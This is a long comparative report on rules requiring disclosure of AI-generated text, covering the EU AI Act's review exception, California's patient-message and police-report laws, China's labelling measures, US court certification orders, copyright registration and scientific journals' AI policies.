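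Read literally, the Code also has a narrower scope than the Act. It applies to text that appeared without review or control "and where no natural or legal person holds editorial responsibility", so it covers only text that lacks both review and editorial responsibility. The Act requires a label if either is missing. The skimmed column on the town's website has a responsible publisher but no review, so it needs a label under the Act but seems to fall outside the Code's definition. The Act prevails, and the drafters probably meant the Code to match it, but a small organisation that read only the Code could easily miss its duty to label.

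Authorities will focus on whether organisations that signed the Code have kept to it, and may reduce a fine for those that have. Organisations that haven't signed must show in some other way that they comply, and should expect more requests for information.

The fines have the same ceiling as those for a missing watermark: €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the ceiling is whichever is lower. A media group with a turnover of €1 billion could pay up to €30 million, and a local publisher with €2 million could pay up to €60,000. The Act lets each country decide how far to fine its own public bodies, so in some countries the health department might pay nothing.

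### Patient messages in California

California's AB 3030 has a similar exception for doctors. The law applies when a hospital, clinic or doctor's practice uses generative AI to write or speak to patients about their clinical information. The message must include a notice that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human. According to Fox Rothschild's *Generative AI and California Health Care Facilities* (2024), the notice goes at the top of an email, on screen throughout an online chat or video, and at both the start and end of an audio message.

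Under California's AB 3030, a message needs neither the notice nor the instructions if a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" it (statute text reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory). The state's medical boards have jurisdiction over breaches by doctors (California Legislature, *California AB 3030 Artificial Intelligence in Health Care Services*, 2024). The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) still described the notice requirement as existing law in August 2026.

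The two laws hardly overlap. If a clinic writes to tell a mother that her son's blood test shows no immunity to measles, the Californian rule applies, but Article 50(4) of the EU law does not, because the message is private correspondence. The measles column falls under Article 50(4) but not the Californian rule, because it informs the public and concerns no particular patient.

California and the Commission also define a sufficient check differently. California requires a licensed reviewer, and a licence is easy to verify, but the exemption itself doesn't explain what reviewing involves. A doctor who glances at forty AI replies between appointments could argue that they have "read and reviewed" them all. The Commission describes the check in some detail but leaves the reviewer's qualifications vague. The doctor's review does have one advantage over a newspaper editor's, because the patient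 can ask the doctor about the message at the next visit.

California's legislature considered requiring the AI notice even on messages that a human had reviewed. Under an earlier version of the bill, which the California Assembly analysed, the notice could also have mentioned the review. The Medical Board of California (2024) lists the full exemption for reviewed messages among later amendments. Lawmakers may have feared that a warning on every message would worry patients needlessly, or that doctors who had to include it anyway would stop checking the messages. Still, the earlier version could have told patients both that AI generated the message and that a human reviewed it, which they might want to know.

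The EU applies similar reasoning to Article 50(1), the rule that people must know when they are talking to an AI. When a service mixes AI replies with human ones, the Commission wants the AI replies disclosed, unless the people who serve as the customer's main contact have properly reviewed and sent them. It isn't enough that a human might step in. By that reasoning, if Rob Ashton's campaign staff had read and sent each chatbot reply themselves, the Reddit users who complained would probably have had no right to a notice under EU law.

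### The case for letting review replace the label

The Commission's stated purpose is to reduce large-scale deception, misinformation and manipulation, and to help people make informed decisions. The Code's drafters see those dangers in public-interest text that appears without human review and editorial control. The exception therefore focuses the labeling duty on publishers such as a website that posts 500 unread articles a day, which is a bigger threat than a department that checks one column.

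The drafters also insist that a label is meant to inform people of a text's artificial origin, not its trustworthiness. This is hard to reconcile with the exception. Checking the column doesn't change its origin, so if the label were only about origin, the checked column would need one too. The exception makes sense if the label is also a warning that perhaps nobody has checked the text, which is more or less how a parent would want to use it.

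There is a good practical argument for the exception. Many publishers would rather not print an AI label, so the exception gives them a reason to pay for fact-checking. That is probably better for the parent than a label. If a column gave the wrong age for the second dose, a label might make the parent more cautious, but a competent reviewer would correct the age.

Press freedom is another reason for the final Code's lighter paperwork. The Code promises that its rules on review won't affect editorial independence or the confidentiality of journalists' sources. If newspapers had to keep a file on how they edited each AI-assisted article, an inspector who read it might learn more than whether somebody had checked the facts. This is a fair reason for lighter paperwork at newspapers, but a weaker one for town health departments and listed companies, which also benefit from it.

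In June 2026 the European Broadcasting Union, which represents public broadcasters, and several associations of private broadcasters wrote to the Commission about its draft guidelines. They mainly objected to the definition of a deepfake, which they thought would force them to label a great deal of harmless material. In the EBU's *European media call on the Commission to refrain from unhelpful labelling obligations* (2026), its lawyer Sophia Wistehube warned that if labels were everywhere, "people will stop noticing them". The *Joint Letter on AI Transparency and Labelling Guidelines* (2026) from ACT, an association of commercial broadcasters that signed the letter, calls parts of the draft disproportionate and technically unworkable.

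The reasoning in the broadcasters' letter supports the exception for text, which they were not attacking. They pointed out that they already work under strict editorial standards, with humans responsible for what they broadcast. But professional standards don't guarantee checking. Lawyers have strict duties to check what they file, and many have still filed invented citations.

### What an unlabelled article tells the reader

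A parent who sees no label on the measles column can't conclude that a person wrote it. The Media and Journalism Research Center's *AI transparency in European news media* (2026) gives three possible explanations: a human wrote the article, the rule doesn't cover it, or it qualifies for the exception. This list leaves out the possibility that someone ignored the law.

Some rough arithmetic shows how little the missing label says, even if everyone obeys. Take the Maryland researchers' estimate for American newspapers, that about 9% of articles are at least partly AI-generated, and imagine 1,000 European articles with the same share. That makes 90 AI articles. If editors properly review four out of every five of them, 72 appear without a label and 18 appear with one. The reader then has 982 unlabelled articles, of which 72, or about 7%, are AI text. Before looking for a label, the reader would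 have put the chance at 9%. (The four in five is invented, but a careful industry would have a higher figure, and then the missing label would say even less.)

When there is no label, readers should be able to assume that any AI text has been properly checked, which is arguably more useful to know. But they have to trust the publisher to have done the check. Labels are also hard to interpret because, as the centre points out, some organisations label generously as a matter of policy, so a careful newspaper that labels every AI-assisted article could look worse than a careless one that labels nothing.

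Readers may disagree with the law about when AI-written text needs a label. Piasecki, Morosoli and colleagues (2024), in *AI-generated journalism*, examine how to reconcile the Act's rules for AI-written news with what readers regard as manipulation. A reader who learned that a chatbot had written a column might feel misled even though the editor had checked every line and the newspaper had broken no rule.

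Technology doesn't help the parent much. Byrne (2026), in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*, quotes the former OpenAI researcher Scott Aaronson, who was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools. Even with such tools, the parent couldn't tell whether anyone had checked a column, which usually decides whether the newspaper needed to label it under Article 50(4).

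Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the authority that supervises the rule in their country, and the authority can also act on its own initiative. It would then have to find out what happened inside the department. The amount of editing is poor evidence of review, because a director who checked every claim and found no errors would leave the text unchanged, as would one who never opened the file. A log with a name and a date would show only that somebody had clicked "approve", although it would give the inspector somebody to question.

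The best evidence that nobody reviewed a text is an obvious mistake, such as a reference to a study that doesn't exist. The rule is therefore easiest to enforce after the text has already misled people. Publishing an unreviewed column without a label breaks the law just as clearly when the column happens to be accurate, but almost nobody will find out. That weakens the incentive to check, because a publisher deciding whether to spend an hour reviewing a column will consider the chance of getting caught as well as the size of the fine.

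The Media and Journalism Research Center has designed its study around the same difficulty. It holds that outsiders cannot establish whether an organisation complies with Article 50(4), so it accuses no one of breaking the rule. It also uses no AI detectors because it considers them unreliable. It began with a small group of outlets in Hungary, Romania and Germany, recording what each one publishes about its AI use and who is responsible for its content. It also plans to survey and interview newsrooms about who checks AI text and whether that person can reject it, and will report their answers as unverified accounts.

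## Which laws and courts require disclosure even after a person has signed?

In the EU, a town health director can publish an AI-written measles column without an AI label if the director checks it properly and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. In California, a police officer who signs an AI-drafted report must tell every reader that AI helped write it, however carefully the officer checked it. China's labelling rules have no exception for checked text, and some American judges ask lawyers to disclose AI use even when they have reviewed the result thoroughly. The US Copyright Office also asks about AI use, for a reason that has little to do with accuracy.

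### Police reports in California

California's *Penal Code section 13663* (SB 524, 2025), in effect since January 2026, requires every law enforcement agency to have a policy on reports written wholly or partly by AI. Each such report must prominently name every AI program used and include the sentence "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The officer must also sign to verify that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true and correct.

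The agency must keep the AI's unedited first draft for as long as it keeps the report. For the same period, it must keep an audit trail showing who used the AI and which video or audio the AI worked from.

The section also provides that only the signed report, not an AI draft, is the officer's statement. If the draft says that a suspect "lunged" and the officer changes this to "stepped forward", a defence lawyer shouldn't be able to present "lunged" as the officer's earlier account, because the officer never adopted it. The lawyer can still ask why the draft was different, as long as somebody kept it.

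Draft One, the product that the bill's sponsors singled out, had no way to keep the original draft until recently. It is made by Axon, which also makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras. The software transcribes the audio from an officer's camera, and a language model turns the transcript into a narrative, leaving bracketed gaps for things nobody said aloud. In July 2025, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, found that the original was lost once an officer pasted the text into a report and closed the window. An Axon product manager had told a roundtable that this was deliberate, saying "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches". EFF campaigns against AI-written police reports, but its evidence on this point is the company's own explanation.

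Draft One already asked officers for a signature. The standard statement in Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) has officers confirm that they reviewed the report in detail and are willing to testify to its accuracy. Axon evidently doesn't assume that people read what they sign, because departments can also set the software to insert absurd errors, such as a spy network of "highly trained squirrels", which officers must delete before they can file. Another setting requires officers to change between 10% and 40% of the words. Moving words around counts towards the total, so an officer could meet the target without checking any facts.

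The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025), an analysis of the bill, gives the main reasons a signature seemed insufficient. It warns that officers might trust the software too much and review its drafts less critically. The model infers as well as transcribes. A healthcare worker had told legislators that a similar tool recorded an HIV-positive patient as an intravenous drug user because the patient had mentioned pine needles in the yard. A tired officer could easily miss such an error in a police report, and signing the report would make the error part of the officer's eyewitness account.

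The California Public Defenders Association, which sponsored the bill, told the committee that prosecutors usually rely "virtually 100 per cent" on police reports when they file cases, without any investigation of their own. The defenders have an interest in casting doubt on police evidence, but a report that can support both a charge and a judge's decision to detain someone does need to be reliable. *Governor Signs Bill Requiring Law Enforcement to Disclose Use of AI*, from Senator Jesse Arreguín's office, quotes the association's director, Kate Chatfield, as saying that everyone from the judge to the accused deserves to know who wrote the report.

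The notice also helps people find the reports. When EFF asked for records, the police in Lafayette, Indiana, said they could not list the reports officers had written with Draft One. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, required a disclosure at the bottom of each Draft One report, and found more than 3,000 by searching for the product's name. Without such a notice, a department that later learns the software mishears a particular accent may not know which cases to reopen.

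Police groups opposed the bill. The Peace Officers Research Association of California argued that a notice on every page would make reports seem unreliable and give defence lawyers something to exploit, even if an officer had used AI only to correct grammar. It feared that the definition of AI would catch spell-checkers. This fear was probably misplaced, because the section covers only systems that draft narratives from camera recordings or from an officer's dictation. (An officer who types notes into an ordinary chatbot, much as the director did with the measles column, may therefore escape the section altogether.)

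The complaint about stigma is stronger. The required disclosure is worded the same whether the officer kept every word of the AI's draft or replaced nearly all of them, so a careful officer gets no credit for the work. But if the officer's lawyer can compare the first draft with the final report, the officer can prove that they rewrote it.

The committee also noted that the only randomised trial of such software found no measurable saving in the time officers spent on reports, and suggested that careful review might be why. If so, the officers who save the most time with these tools may be reviewing their reports the least carefully.

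Earlier versions of the bill would have made agencies keep every draft, according to CalMatters (2025), but the enacted text requires only the first. EFF was a little optimistic in welcoming this as a way for judges and lawyers to see which parts the officer wrote and which the computer wrote. Draft One lets officers type or dictate extra details before it generates anything, works those details into the draft, and doesn't store the officer's original notes. Comparing the first draft with the final report will therefore show what changed after the software finished, but not always whether a claim came from the officer or the software.

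Axon now offers a feature that keeps the original draft. It is off by default, and one of its settings deletes drafts when the department deletes the related footage. A California department would break the law if it used this setting and kept its reports longer than its recordings, and Axon's guide warns departments not to use the setting in that situation. The guide also shows that officers can copy up to half of a draft, in small pieces, before the software asks for a signature. They can also delete the automatic notice, but the audit trail still records that they used Draft One.

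Utah passed a law on AI-written police reports before California did. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, went further than either state and told police that they would not accept any AI-assisted narratives for now.

### China's labels

China's rules cover far more text than California's, and they apply from the time a chatbot generates the text until a reader sees it. AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), an English copy of the rules in a database of AI laws, sets out two kinds of label. A visible label is a notice at the start, middle or end of a text, or a prominent notice beside it. A hidden label is information in the file's metadata, including the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content.

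Providers must add the hidden label to the files they generate. They must add the visible one when their service falls under a provision of China's 2022 rules on "deep synthesis", the Chinese legal term for AI-generated media. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* describes that provision as applying where the public is likely to be confused. If a provider lets people download the text, the downloaded file must contain the visible label too.

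A hidden label of this kind is easier to lose than a watermark. It sits in the file's header, so a director who copies 600 words into an email leaves it behind, whereas the watermarks that providers use in the EU are in the choice of words and are copied with the text. China encourages watermarks but doesn't require them. However, investigators might be able to trace the label's reference number, which is attached to one particular output, back to the provider's records, while Anthropic's watermark can't identify the user.

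If the director works in a Chinese city and doesn't want a notice at the top of the column, Article 9 allows the director to ask the provider for a copy without a visible label. The provider may supply one once its service agreement has made the user's labelling obligations and responsibility clear, and it must keep the relevant logs for at least six months. Article 10 still requires users who publish AI-generated content through an online platform to declare it and use the platform's labelling function.

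In China, the director who accepts responsibility for the column must therefore add the label, whereas in the EU a responsible publisher who has checked the column may leave it off. None of the 14 articles in China's measures makes an exception for human review or editorial responsibility, so the director must declare the column even after confirming every figure with the ministry.

The measures set no threshold for how much a person has to rewrite before a text stops being AI-generated. They cover any text "generated or synthesized using AI technology". That plainly includes a chatbot's column with two altered sentences, but it is unclear whether it includes one the director rewrote completely. The user's duty under Article 10 concerns online platforms, so it doesn't seem to apply if the director only sent the column to a printed newspaper.

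Platforms must check for AI-generated content even when users don't declare it. If a file's metadata shows that the content is AI-generated, the platform must tell readers so. If the metadata shows nothing but the user declares AI use, the platform warns that the content *might* be AI-generated. If the user declares nothing either and the platform detects signs of AI, it marks the content as suspected. A director who asks for an unlabeled copy and then declares AI use may therefore get a vaguer notice than one who never removed the label. If a user strips the metadata and declares nothing, the text is flagged only if the platform detects signs of AI, which is difficult without a watermark.

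The purpose of China's labelling rules helps explain why they have no exception for text a person has reviewed. Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* translates an article by an official of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, who presents labelling as a response to people using AI to fabricate and spread false information. People who spread rumours on purpose could use such an exception by claiming to have reviewed them. The European Commission worries about the same abuse, but it relies on publishers whom regulators can find and fine. The drawback of China's approach is that the health department's carefully checked column gets the same label as a rumour, so the label can't help a parent tell them apart.

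Caixin Global (2025) reported that by the time enforcement began on 1 September 2025, companies including the AI developers DeepSeek and Zhipu AI and the social platforms Douyin and Xiaohongshu had added watermarks, disclaimers or detection tools. The report is good evidence that companies changed their products, but it doesn't show how many users declare their texts.

### Court filings

American judges have disagreed since 2023 about whether lawyers should have to disclose their use of AI. Nina Wang, a federal judge in Colorado, issued one of the broader orders. Her *Standing Order Regarding the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Court Filings* (Wang, 2025) requires a certificate with every filing, including those written without AI. Everyone who helped draft the filing must sign the certificate. If AI drafted any of the language, "even if later edited by a human", they must certify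 that a person has checked that language for accuracy and that the cited authorities exist. The judge can strike a filing that lacks the certificate, though the party may file it again.

Wang's order would have helped Peter LoDuca, the lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca* who didn't know his colleague had used ChatGPT. The colleague would have had to sign the certificate too, which would have given LoDuca a reason to ask about the cases. Wang's sample wording also has lawyers state that their client knew about the AI and agreed to it, which is more than the American Bar Association asks for in routine uses.

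*No Constitutional Problem with Compelling AI Disclosures in Court Filings* (2026), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, covers a challenge to Judge Wang's order requiring such disclosures. The plaintiff in *Hessert v. Street Dog Coalition* argued that the order compelled speech in violation of the First Amendment and intruded on work product, the confidential material that lawyers prepare for a case. Wang dismissed these arguments as "without merit" in April 2026. Her brief defence of her own order isn't strong authority, but courts already limit the length of filings and specify who must sign them, and a required line about AI looks like a similar requirement.

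Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence* describes an order from the Western District of North Carolina requiring lawyers to certify that they did not use AI to help prepare a brief, which is closer to a ban than to a disclosure rule. In October 2026, judges in Cherokee County, Georgia, began to require disclaimers on filings prepared with AI, according to WSB-TV's *Metro Atlanta judges now requiring AI disclaimers* (2026). Their order followed the use of AI to draft motions in a murder case.

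Many lawyers think these disclosure requirements are unnecessary. Law Week Colorado's *Rule 11 Is enough* points out that in Colorado, as in the federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing already vouches for having made a reasonable inquiry, and a court must penalise a lawyer who breaks this rule. On this view, a judge gains nothing from learning that AI was involved, because an invented case is equally useless whether a chatbot or an associate made it up.

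Some courts accepted that argument. Gabriel Fuentes, a federal magistrate judge in Illinois, withdrew his own disclosure order because he found it no longer necessary and slightly burdensome. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, dropped a proposed AI rule in 2024 after lawyers objected that existing rules were enough, and several law scholars told Law360 that they hoped other courts would follow. The Eastern District of Texas took a middle course, revising its AI rule while stressing that the ordinary signature duties apply however someone prepares a filing, according to JD Supra's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule*. Another federal court in Texas requires lawyers to certify AI use on the first page of a brief.

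The Tenth Circuit, the appeals court for Colorado and several neighbouring states, ruled in 2001 that lawyers who ghostwrite appeal briefs must sign them. In September 2026 it took the opposite course from the Fifth Circuit, proposing that anyone who prepares a filing with AI certify that a person has checked the authorities, quotations and legal analysis. InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a Reuters story, reports the court's explanation. Its clerk, Chris Wolpert, conceded that lawyers already have to check their filings but said the court kept receiving AI-assisted ones that nobody had checked properly.

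The 10th Circuit's final rule, posted in November, requires lawyers and people representing themselves to certify that a human has verified every cited authority and quotation, according to Henderson (2026) in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*. From the start of 2027, the court can respond to violations by treating the affected argument as waived, striking the document or dismissing the appeal. It can also impose fines or make the offender pay some of the opponent's legal fees.

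Opponents of such rules can fairly ask why a lawyer who ignores one certification would respect another. A new certification may help most with people who have no lawyer. They have probably never heard of Rule 11, and an instruction to look up each case is much easier to follow than a duty of "reasonable inquiry".

If only AI-assisted filings need a certificate, as in the proposal, the judge learns from it that AI was used, but if every filing needs one, the judge learns only that somebody has checked the citations. That check is enough for a court concerned about false citations, and several courts require only that. Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* describes a rule for that state's courts under which filers must independently verify the citations and evidence that AI produces or risk losing the case.

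The need for these rules may be shrinking. Henderson reports that Damien Charlotin, who keeps the database of such cases, thinks invented citations have become less common this year because people know about the problem and the models have improved. His database has kept growing, but it counts court decisions, which can come months after the filing, so the growth may reflect older filings.

No national rule seems likely soon. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that the federal judiciary's rulemaking efforts have stalled over concerns about the burden on lawyers and how to define AI, and that officials are close to shelving their most prominent project. As of December 2026, a lawyer's duty to disclose AI use therefore depends on the court and sometimes on the individual judge.

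### Copyright registration

Since March 2023, US Copyright Office guidance has required people who register a work to disclose any AI-generated material that is more than *de minimis* (trivial), describe what a human contributed, and leave the AI material out of their claim. An applicant who knowingly hides it can lose the benefit of the registration, which American authors normally need before they can sue for copying.

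Copyright protects only what a human author created, and adopting a text doesn't make anyone its author. A human ghostwriter could have sold the director the copyright to the measles column, but a chatbot has no copyright to sell. The Copyright Office concluded in its January 2025 report on copyrightability that prompts alone don't give users of current systems enough control to count as authors of the output. In Goffman's terms, signing the column makes the director its principal, but copyright depends on who the author is.

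The director could therefore claim at most the two rewritten sentences, and perhaps not even those if they are short and plain. Checking the vaccination figures gives the director no copyright, because nobody can own a fact. A more active editor can claim more. In 2024 the Office registered a novel that Elisa Shupe had written with ChatGPT, but only for her selection, coordination and arrangement of the AI-generated text, so copying a single sentence of that text would not infringe her copyright.

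The duty protects other people's freedom to reuse text that nobody owns, so even the most thorough review doesn't remove it. The disclosure reaches few readers because the column itself needs no notice, the Office keeps the information in its register, and hardly anyone registers a newspaper column.

### Text that American labelling laws leave out

The Californian police rule, the court orders and the copyright form all concern people who write for the state or submit something to it. American law is much less likely to require disclosure for text that private people address to the public. According to a 2025 summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, California's AI Transparency Act requires large AI providers to offer a detection tool and an optional visible disclosure for images, video and audio. The Act does not cover text, so it might help a parent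 in Sacramento check the photograph beside the measles column but not the column itself.

One existing law on the committee's list covers official text. When a California state agency uses generative AI to communicate directly with someone about government services or benefits, the message must carry a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human employee. The summary mentions no exception for messages that an official has checked, although California made such an exception for doctors in AB 3030.

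Free-speech law explains some of the hesitation. *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems*, from the free-speech advocacy group FIRE, objects to bills in Washington, Massachusetts, New York and Texas that would require disclosure of AI use whatever the content. FIRE argues that the First Amendment requires such laws to address a particular problem, and that these bills don't. A rule limited to police reports is far easier to defend against this objection, because the state is regulating its own officers' work and can cite the risk that a false report might send someone to jail.

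The NY FAIR News Act, as introduced in February 2026, would require news organisations to label text substantially written by generative AI and to have a person with editorial control review it before publication. California requires both for police reports. A New York newspaper would have a stronger free-speech objection than a police department, because the state would be telling the press what to print.

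### The rules compared

The table gives the position in December 2026 and includes the EU rule and the Californian rule on patient messages for comparison.

| Jurisdiction and rule | Text covered | Who must disclose | To whom | Does review end the duty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50(4) | Published AI text on matters of public interest | The deployer | The public | Yes, if somebody also holds editorial responsibility |
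| California, AB 3030 | AI messages about a patient's clinical information | The hospital, clinic or doctor's practice | The patient | Yes, if a licensed or certified provider reads and reviews the message |
| California, Penal Code 13663 | Police reports that AI drafts from recordings or dictation | The officer, under the agency's policy | Anyone who reads the report | No |
| California, state agencies | AI messages about government services and benefits | The agency | The recipient | No exception in the committee's summary |
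| China, labelling measures | AI-generated text from online services | The provider, or the user who publishes it; platforms add warnings | Readers | No |
| Colorado, Judge Wang's order | Every filing, with or without AI | Everyone who helped to draft it | The court | No |
| Tenth Circuit, from 2027 | Appeal filings | The lawyer or self-represented party | The court | No; the filer must certify the review |
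| Fifth Circuit | No AI rule | Nobody, unless a judge asks | The judge who asks | Ordinary signature duties apply |
| US Copyright Office | Works with more than trivial AI material | The person registering the work | The Office | No |

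## What do journals and other publishers ask authors to disclose?

Publishers can require disclosure without a statute because authors must accept their terms to be published. A journal can reject a paper, or retract it years later, if the author breaks those terms. Scientific journals have used this power more than most publishers. They largely agree on the principles but disagree about fairly ordinary cases, such as whether an author must disclose using a chatbot to tidy a clumsy paragraph.

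### Why a chatbot can't be an author

Soon after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, at least four papers listed it as a co-author, according to *2026 AI Guidelines from JAMA* (2026), an article by Editage, which sells editing services to researchers. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals on misconduct, rejected AI authorship in February 2023. COPE (2023) reasoned that an AI tool can't take responsibility for a paper and, because it isn't a legal entity, can't declare a conflict of interest or manage a licence agreement. It also says that authors who use an AI tool must disclose which one they used and how, and that they are responsible even for the parts it wrote.

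Most journals now follow all three rules. *Artificial intelligence policies in neurology journals* covers 100 journals, of which 97 barred AI authors and 96 required authors to disclose AI use. *Endorsement of artificial intelligence guidelines across leading endocrinology journals* gives similar figures for the 84 journals in its sample that mentioned AI. The two samples differ on AI-generated content, which 77 of the 100 neurology journals allowed but only 22 of the 84 endocrinology journals did. Some of that gap may come from how the two teams read vague instructions, since endocrinology editors have no obvious reason to be stricter than neurology editors.

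*Use of artificial intelligence tools in the publishing process* quotes the four conditions for authorship set by the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). An author must have contributed substantially to the study, drafted the paper or reviewed it critically, approved the final version, and agreed to be accountable for it. A chatbot may well have drafted the paper, but it can't approve it or answer for it. Because critical review can take the place of drafting, a researcher who ran a vaccine trial, let a chatbot write it up and then reviewed the draft critically can still be an author. The academics who signed Wyeth's ready-made reviews would have had more trouble qualifying, mainly because of the first condition. In Goffman's terms, a journal requires its authors to be the principal, who is responsible for the text, but not the "author", who chooses the words.

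ICMJE (2026) expanded its guidance on AI in January. Under *Use of AI by Authors*, journals should require authors to disclose at submission whether they used AI in producing the work. Authors who did should describe how in both the cover letter, which readers don't see, and the appropriate section of the paper. In a new section, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, ICMJE asks authors to name the tool and its purpose, and asks editors and reviewers to be equally open about their own use.

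Failing to disclose may call for corrective action and "may be construed as misconduct in some circumstances", which leaves a lot to the journal's discretion. An author who checked every sentence and made no errors could still be in trouble for not disclosing how they wrote the text. The EU does not require a label on public-interest text that has been properly reviewed, but ICMJE expects authors both to review and to disclose.

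### Where the duty starts

Neither ICMJE nor COPE sets a minimum amount of AI use that authors must disclose, so a literal reading would require them to report using a chatbot to fix one comma. Most publishers do set a minimum, but it varies.

Suppose a researcher writes a clumsy paragraph about vaccination rates and asks a chatbot to make it clearer. The chatbot keeps all the facts but splits a long sentence, moves the main finding to the front and changes a third of the words.

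At *Science* the researcher probably wouldn't have to declare this. Manusights' *Science (AAAS) AI Policy*, a guide from a company that checks manuscripts before submission, reports that the journal exempts language editing for clarity but requires authors to disclose AI drafting and translation in the acknowledgments, with the model's name and version. The editor-in-chief of *Science* banned all AI-generated text in January 2023, and the journal lifted the ban that November, according to Times Higher Education's *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers*. A slide presentation by AAAS, the association that publishes *Science*, shows that after the ban was lifted, authors had to declare the prompt as well as the version.

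Elsevier, one of the largest scientific publishers, would probably want a declaration for the same paragraph. Its *Generative AI policies for journals* exempt basic checks of grammar, spelling and punctuation but not "substantive changes to sentence structure or organization". They also exempt specialist software that authors use solely because of a disability.

Until recently, Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature*, exempted "AI assisted copy editing" from disclosure, including changes of wording and tone. Under its current *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers*, authors should declare such editing in a statement at the end of the paper. But *Springer Nature journal policies* (2026), the company's August framework, is softer. It rates AI uses green, amber or red, and language polishing is green, where disclosure "enhances trust and transparency". That reads more like encouragement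 than a requirement, so an author could cite it to justify not disclosing. Extensive copy editing is amber and needs both disclosure and human oversight.

The green category also includes comparing possible methods and stress-testing research questions, which have little to do with language and could change a paper far more than polishing does.

Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, finds the criteria unclear because many journals require disclosure when AI is used to "revise, or edit" but not when it checks grammar. One click in a word processor can now do both. Open Library of Humanities, a publisher of humanities journals, allows for this by asking authors to declare "substantial, known uses". Its managing editor, Simon Everett, points out in *New Artificial Intelligence Policy released by OLH* that people don't always know when their software is using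 generative AI.

Computer science conferences and publishers often ask for more. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, required authors to disclose any use of a language model for its 2026 meeting. Xexéo reports that the Association for Computing Machinery allows AI-generated content if authors fully disclose it. In its guidance, IEEE's robotics society asks authors to identify the system, the affected sections and the level of use. Brazil's national research council went further in March 2026, requiring researchers it supports to declare any use of generative AI, whatever the tool or stage of the work, and forbidding them to submit its output as if a human had written it.

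Publishers' rules differ most on references. An author who uses a chatbot to help gather them does not have to declare it at *Science* but must at an Elsevier journal. The *JAMA* journals, a group of medical titles, do not allow authors to use AI to produce references.

A group backed by COPE, the International Science Council and others is trying to agree on one standard. Weaver, McNeice and colleagues (2026) published a draft for comment in July in *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure*. It would require disclosure when AI "substantively shapes or replaces human judgement" or otherwise has a substantive influence on the research or its reporting. Authors would ask whether a peer in their field would reasonably need to know about the AI to understand the work or judge its reliability. Spell-checking, grammar correction, polishing and formatting would generally be exempt,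 though several small uses together could require disclosure. The drafters rejected a percentage threshold because there is no clear way to calculate one.

If a researcher hands a decision to an AI tool, the proposed duty applies "even if a human researcher later validated or verified the result". This is sound for research, where readers want to know how the authors reached a result as well as whether it is right. The duty's weakness is that authors decide what their peers need to know. Fang, Wen and Lee found that writers see less need for disclosure than readers do, so authors will tend to disclose less than readers want. The test will also be applied differently across subjects. Weaver and colleagues note that philosophers may regard AI language editing as substantive while other researchers call it routine.

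### JAMA's rules of August 2026

*JAMA*, the American Medical Association's journal, published *Updated Guidance for Author Use of AI in Medical Publication*, by its executive managing editor Annette Flanagin and colleagues, on 10 August 2026. *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026), an article on the rheumatology news site RheumNow, summarises the reasons for the update. Editors were receiving more papers that cited nonexistent work, sometimes under the names of real researchers. They were also receiving a surge of opinion pieces and letters, often from people with no expertise in the subject and presumably written with AI's help. Few authors disclosed AI use, some because they feared disclosure would bias editors against them and others because they didn't know how to disclose it.

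The rules fall into three groups:

- **No disclosure needed:** grammar and spelling checks.
- **Allowed with disclosure:** preparing a manuscript, translating it, searching the literature, making charts from the study's results, and using AI in the research itself.
- **Barred:** generating or formatting references; drafting opinion pieces, letters to the editor or online comments; writing replies to reviewers and editors; and creating or altering clinical images, unless the image work is part of the study's declared methods.

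According to Editage, the main change is that *JAMA* now forbids several uses of AI that it had discouraged or left unclear. Manusights reports that *JAMA*'s instructions cover AI used for revision as well as for creating content, so the researcher with the clumsy paragraph would have to disclose using it.

Authors must give the software's name, version and manufacturer and the dates of use, describe how and where they used it, and confirm that they take responsibility for the result. RheumNow's article ends with a disclosure in which the writer reports using AI to research and organise the piece and accepts responsibility for its accuracy. This is more than most writers disclose, but it would not be enough for a *JAMA* acknowledgment because it omits the tool, the version and the dates.

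*JAMA* still holds authors responsible for everything they submit, "whether AI generated or assisted or produced solely by humans" (quoted in NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors*, 2026). The bans therefore reflect a judgment that responsibility and disclosure weren't enough for some kinds of text.

### What a ban adds

A disclosure rule lets an honest and careful author use a chatbot's draft, but a ban does not. If the health director turned the measles column into a letter to *JAMA*, checked every figure and named the chatbot in the acknowledgments, the letter would still break the journal's rules.

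Anyone can look up a reference in a minute or two, so Editage's suggestion that *JAMA* drew its line where verification is impossible can't be right for references. The problem is that authors don't check them. Ordinary reference software does the same job without inventing anything, so the ban barely inconveniences honest authors.

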